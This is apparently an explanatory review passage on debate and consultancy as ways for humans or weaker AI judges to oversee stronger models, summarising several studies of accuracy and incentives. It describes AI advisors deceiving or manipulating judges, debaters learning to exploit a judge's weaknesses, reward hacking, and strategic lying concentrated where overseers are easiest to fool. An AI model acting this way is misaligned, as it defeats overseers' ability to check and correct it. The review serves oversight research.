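In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study with 507 people on little-known technologies such as supersonic airliners. They recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs about each topic. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, played the advisors. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate and went from 51.25% to 48.75% in assigned consultancy.

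The gain from debate was statistically significant, but it may be overstated. The debate group started below 50%, so some of its gain could have come from people who had guessed wrong and then guessed again. The groups' final scores were also only 9 points apart, a difference that chance could produce with about 80 or 90 people in each group. Rahman and colleagues' result makes this one more convincing.

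Combining people's verdicts worked better. When Carro and colleagues regrouped the answers and gave more weight to those from more confident people, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. With a simple majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Discussing the debate in small groups did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

Weighting the votes by confidence makes sense because confident verdicts were more often correct. Among people who had read a debate, 61.3% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 74.0% of those given with confidence of at least 75 out of 100. An organization could use confidence to decide which verdicts need another review, although about a quarter of the confident ones were still wrong.

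### When an AI judges the debate

Human overseers are slow and expensive, so developers also want weaker AI models to judge stronger ones. Results so far are mixed. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance, and that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

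The researchers also gave some AI judges true or false beliefs and had them discuss the debates in panels. Judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than incorrect ones when the panel consisted of copies of one model, but the reverse was true when it consisted of different models. Adding more copies of the same judge therefore seems a poor defense against a persuasive advisor.

Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on a wide range of tasks. Judges were more accurate with debate than with assigned consultancy. But when the judge could see the same material as the debaters, debate was only about as good as having the judge answer directly. Some of debate's advantage in the story experiments may therefore have come from showing the judge evidence it otherwise couldn't see.

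In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a judge that can already see the whole problem. One model wrote a program or solved a logic puzzle and defended its answer. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the first model defended its answer without a critic.

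Debate helped in three of the five pairs of models tested. In those pairs, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many right answers as before, so the critic had enabled them to discount selectively. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

In the two pairs where debate made no difference, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers. The judges also checked the answers much less often once a critic had spoken, and took the critic's objection as testimony instead of verifying it. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest testing in advance whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Five pairs are too few for a general rule, and programs and puzzles are easier to check than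 most of what people oversee.

### Is assigned consultancy a fair comparison?

Debate looks good partly because it is usually compared with a weak baseline, assigned consultancy, in which a single AI argues for the wrong answer half the time. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) object in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that beating this baseline shows little more than that hearing both sides is better than hearing only one. A real assistant would usually argue for the answer it thinks is right, as in Recchia and colleagues' studies of open consultancy, where the AI was right three-quarters of the time.

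When Kenton and colleagues let the advisor choose its own answer, AI judges did slightly better with a consultant than with a debate if the advisor chose correctly, but much worse if it chose wrongly. Which set-up is better overall therefore depends on how often the advisor is wrong.

Suppose an overseer accepts 90% of a consultant's correct answers and 50% of its incorrect ones, and is right in 80% of debates. Consultancy is then better than debate if the consultant is right more than 75% of the time, and worse if it is right less often than that. For example, the overseer is right 70% of the time with a consultant that is right half the time, and 86% of the time with one that is right 90% of the time.

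Open consultancy rewards trust in models that happen to be honest. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine an overseer who believes everything the AI says. In a quick test on school mathematics problems, the model they used chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so this overseer would have scored very well without doing any oversight. That score wouldn't show what would happen if a later model had a reason to lie.

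One proposal is to measure how much better an advisor does by telling the truth than by lying. If an overseer gives a truthful advisor's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying advisor's answer 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of those probabilities is about 0.29. A larger difference gives the advisor more reason to be honest, and researchers can calculate it without guessing how often the advisor will lie.

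By this measure, debate did best in a small test with 100 mathematics problems and one AI judge. Consultancy did worse than having the judge answer alone, and worse than having the judge read a single argument without being able to reply. The researchers suggest that the conversation gave the advisor more chances to manipulate the judge, though the judge was a small model and people might respond differently.

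Assigned consultancy is therefore a reasonable test of what happens when an advisor lies, but it gives a poor estimate of how an ordinary assistant affects accuracy. Elasky and colleagues found that debate can also beat open consultancy, so debate's advantage doesn't come entirely from forcing consultants to defend wrong answers. No comparable experiment has yet shown this for human overseers.

### How approval can reward persuasion

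Training on human ratings can make an AI misleading without anyone instructing it to mislead, because the training rewards answers that merely sound right when raters can't check them. Michael and colleagues describe assigned consultancy as a worst-case version of this training, because it deliberately creates dishonesty that might otherwise arise by accident.

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and raters approve 80% of its correct answers and 50% of its incorrect ones. Its approval rate is 71%. If training makes its incorrect answers more polished, so that raters approve 70% of them, the approval rate rises to 77%. The developer sees an improvement, but the model is no more accurate. The raters have become worse at catching its mistakes, and their discrimination (d′) has fallen from about 0.84 to 0.32.

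Khan and colleagues' experiment resembles one step of this process. They selected arguments for persuasiveness without checking whether they were true, and this helped consultants with wrong answers most. They didn't train the advisors, so the experiment doesn't show how far training would push a model in this direction.

Debate might reduce the problem, since an opponent gains by exposing a false argument. Carro and colleagues mention two training experiments from 2026 with different implications. In one, debate training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, debate training led to less reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring) than standard training on an AI's ratings.

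A judge's errors also matter more in training than in a single decision. Elasky and colleagues point out that approving a wrong answer teaches the model that faulty reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. An overseer whose verdicts train a model may therefore want to be more skeptical than one who only wants to be right as often as possible.

### Advisors that don't choose when to lie

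The human advisors in Cain's experiments chose how far to exaggerate, but they had the same reason to exaggerate in every round. The AI consultants had even less choice, because the experimenter told them which answer to defend. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that all such experiments assume that a model told to deceive will behave much like one that deceives for its own reasons.

Even if that assumption holds, random assignment spreads the lies across easy and hard cases, while a strategic advisor would concentrate them where overseers are easiest to fool. Suppose overseers would believe a false answer 30% of the time on three-quarters of questions, and 90% of the time on the rest. If an experiment assigned false answers at random, overseers would believe 45% of them. An advisor that lied only on the easier targets would succeed 90% of the time.
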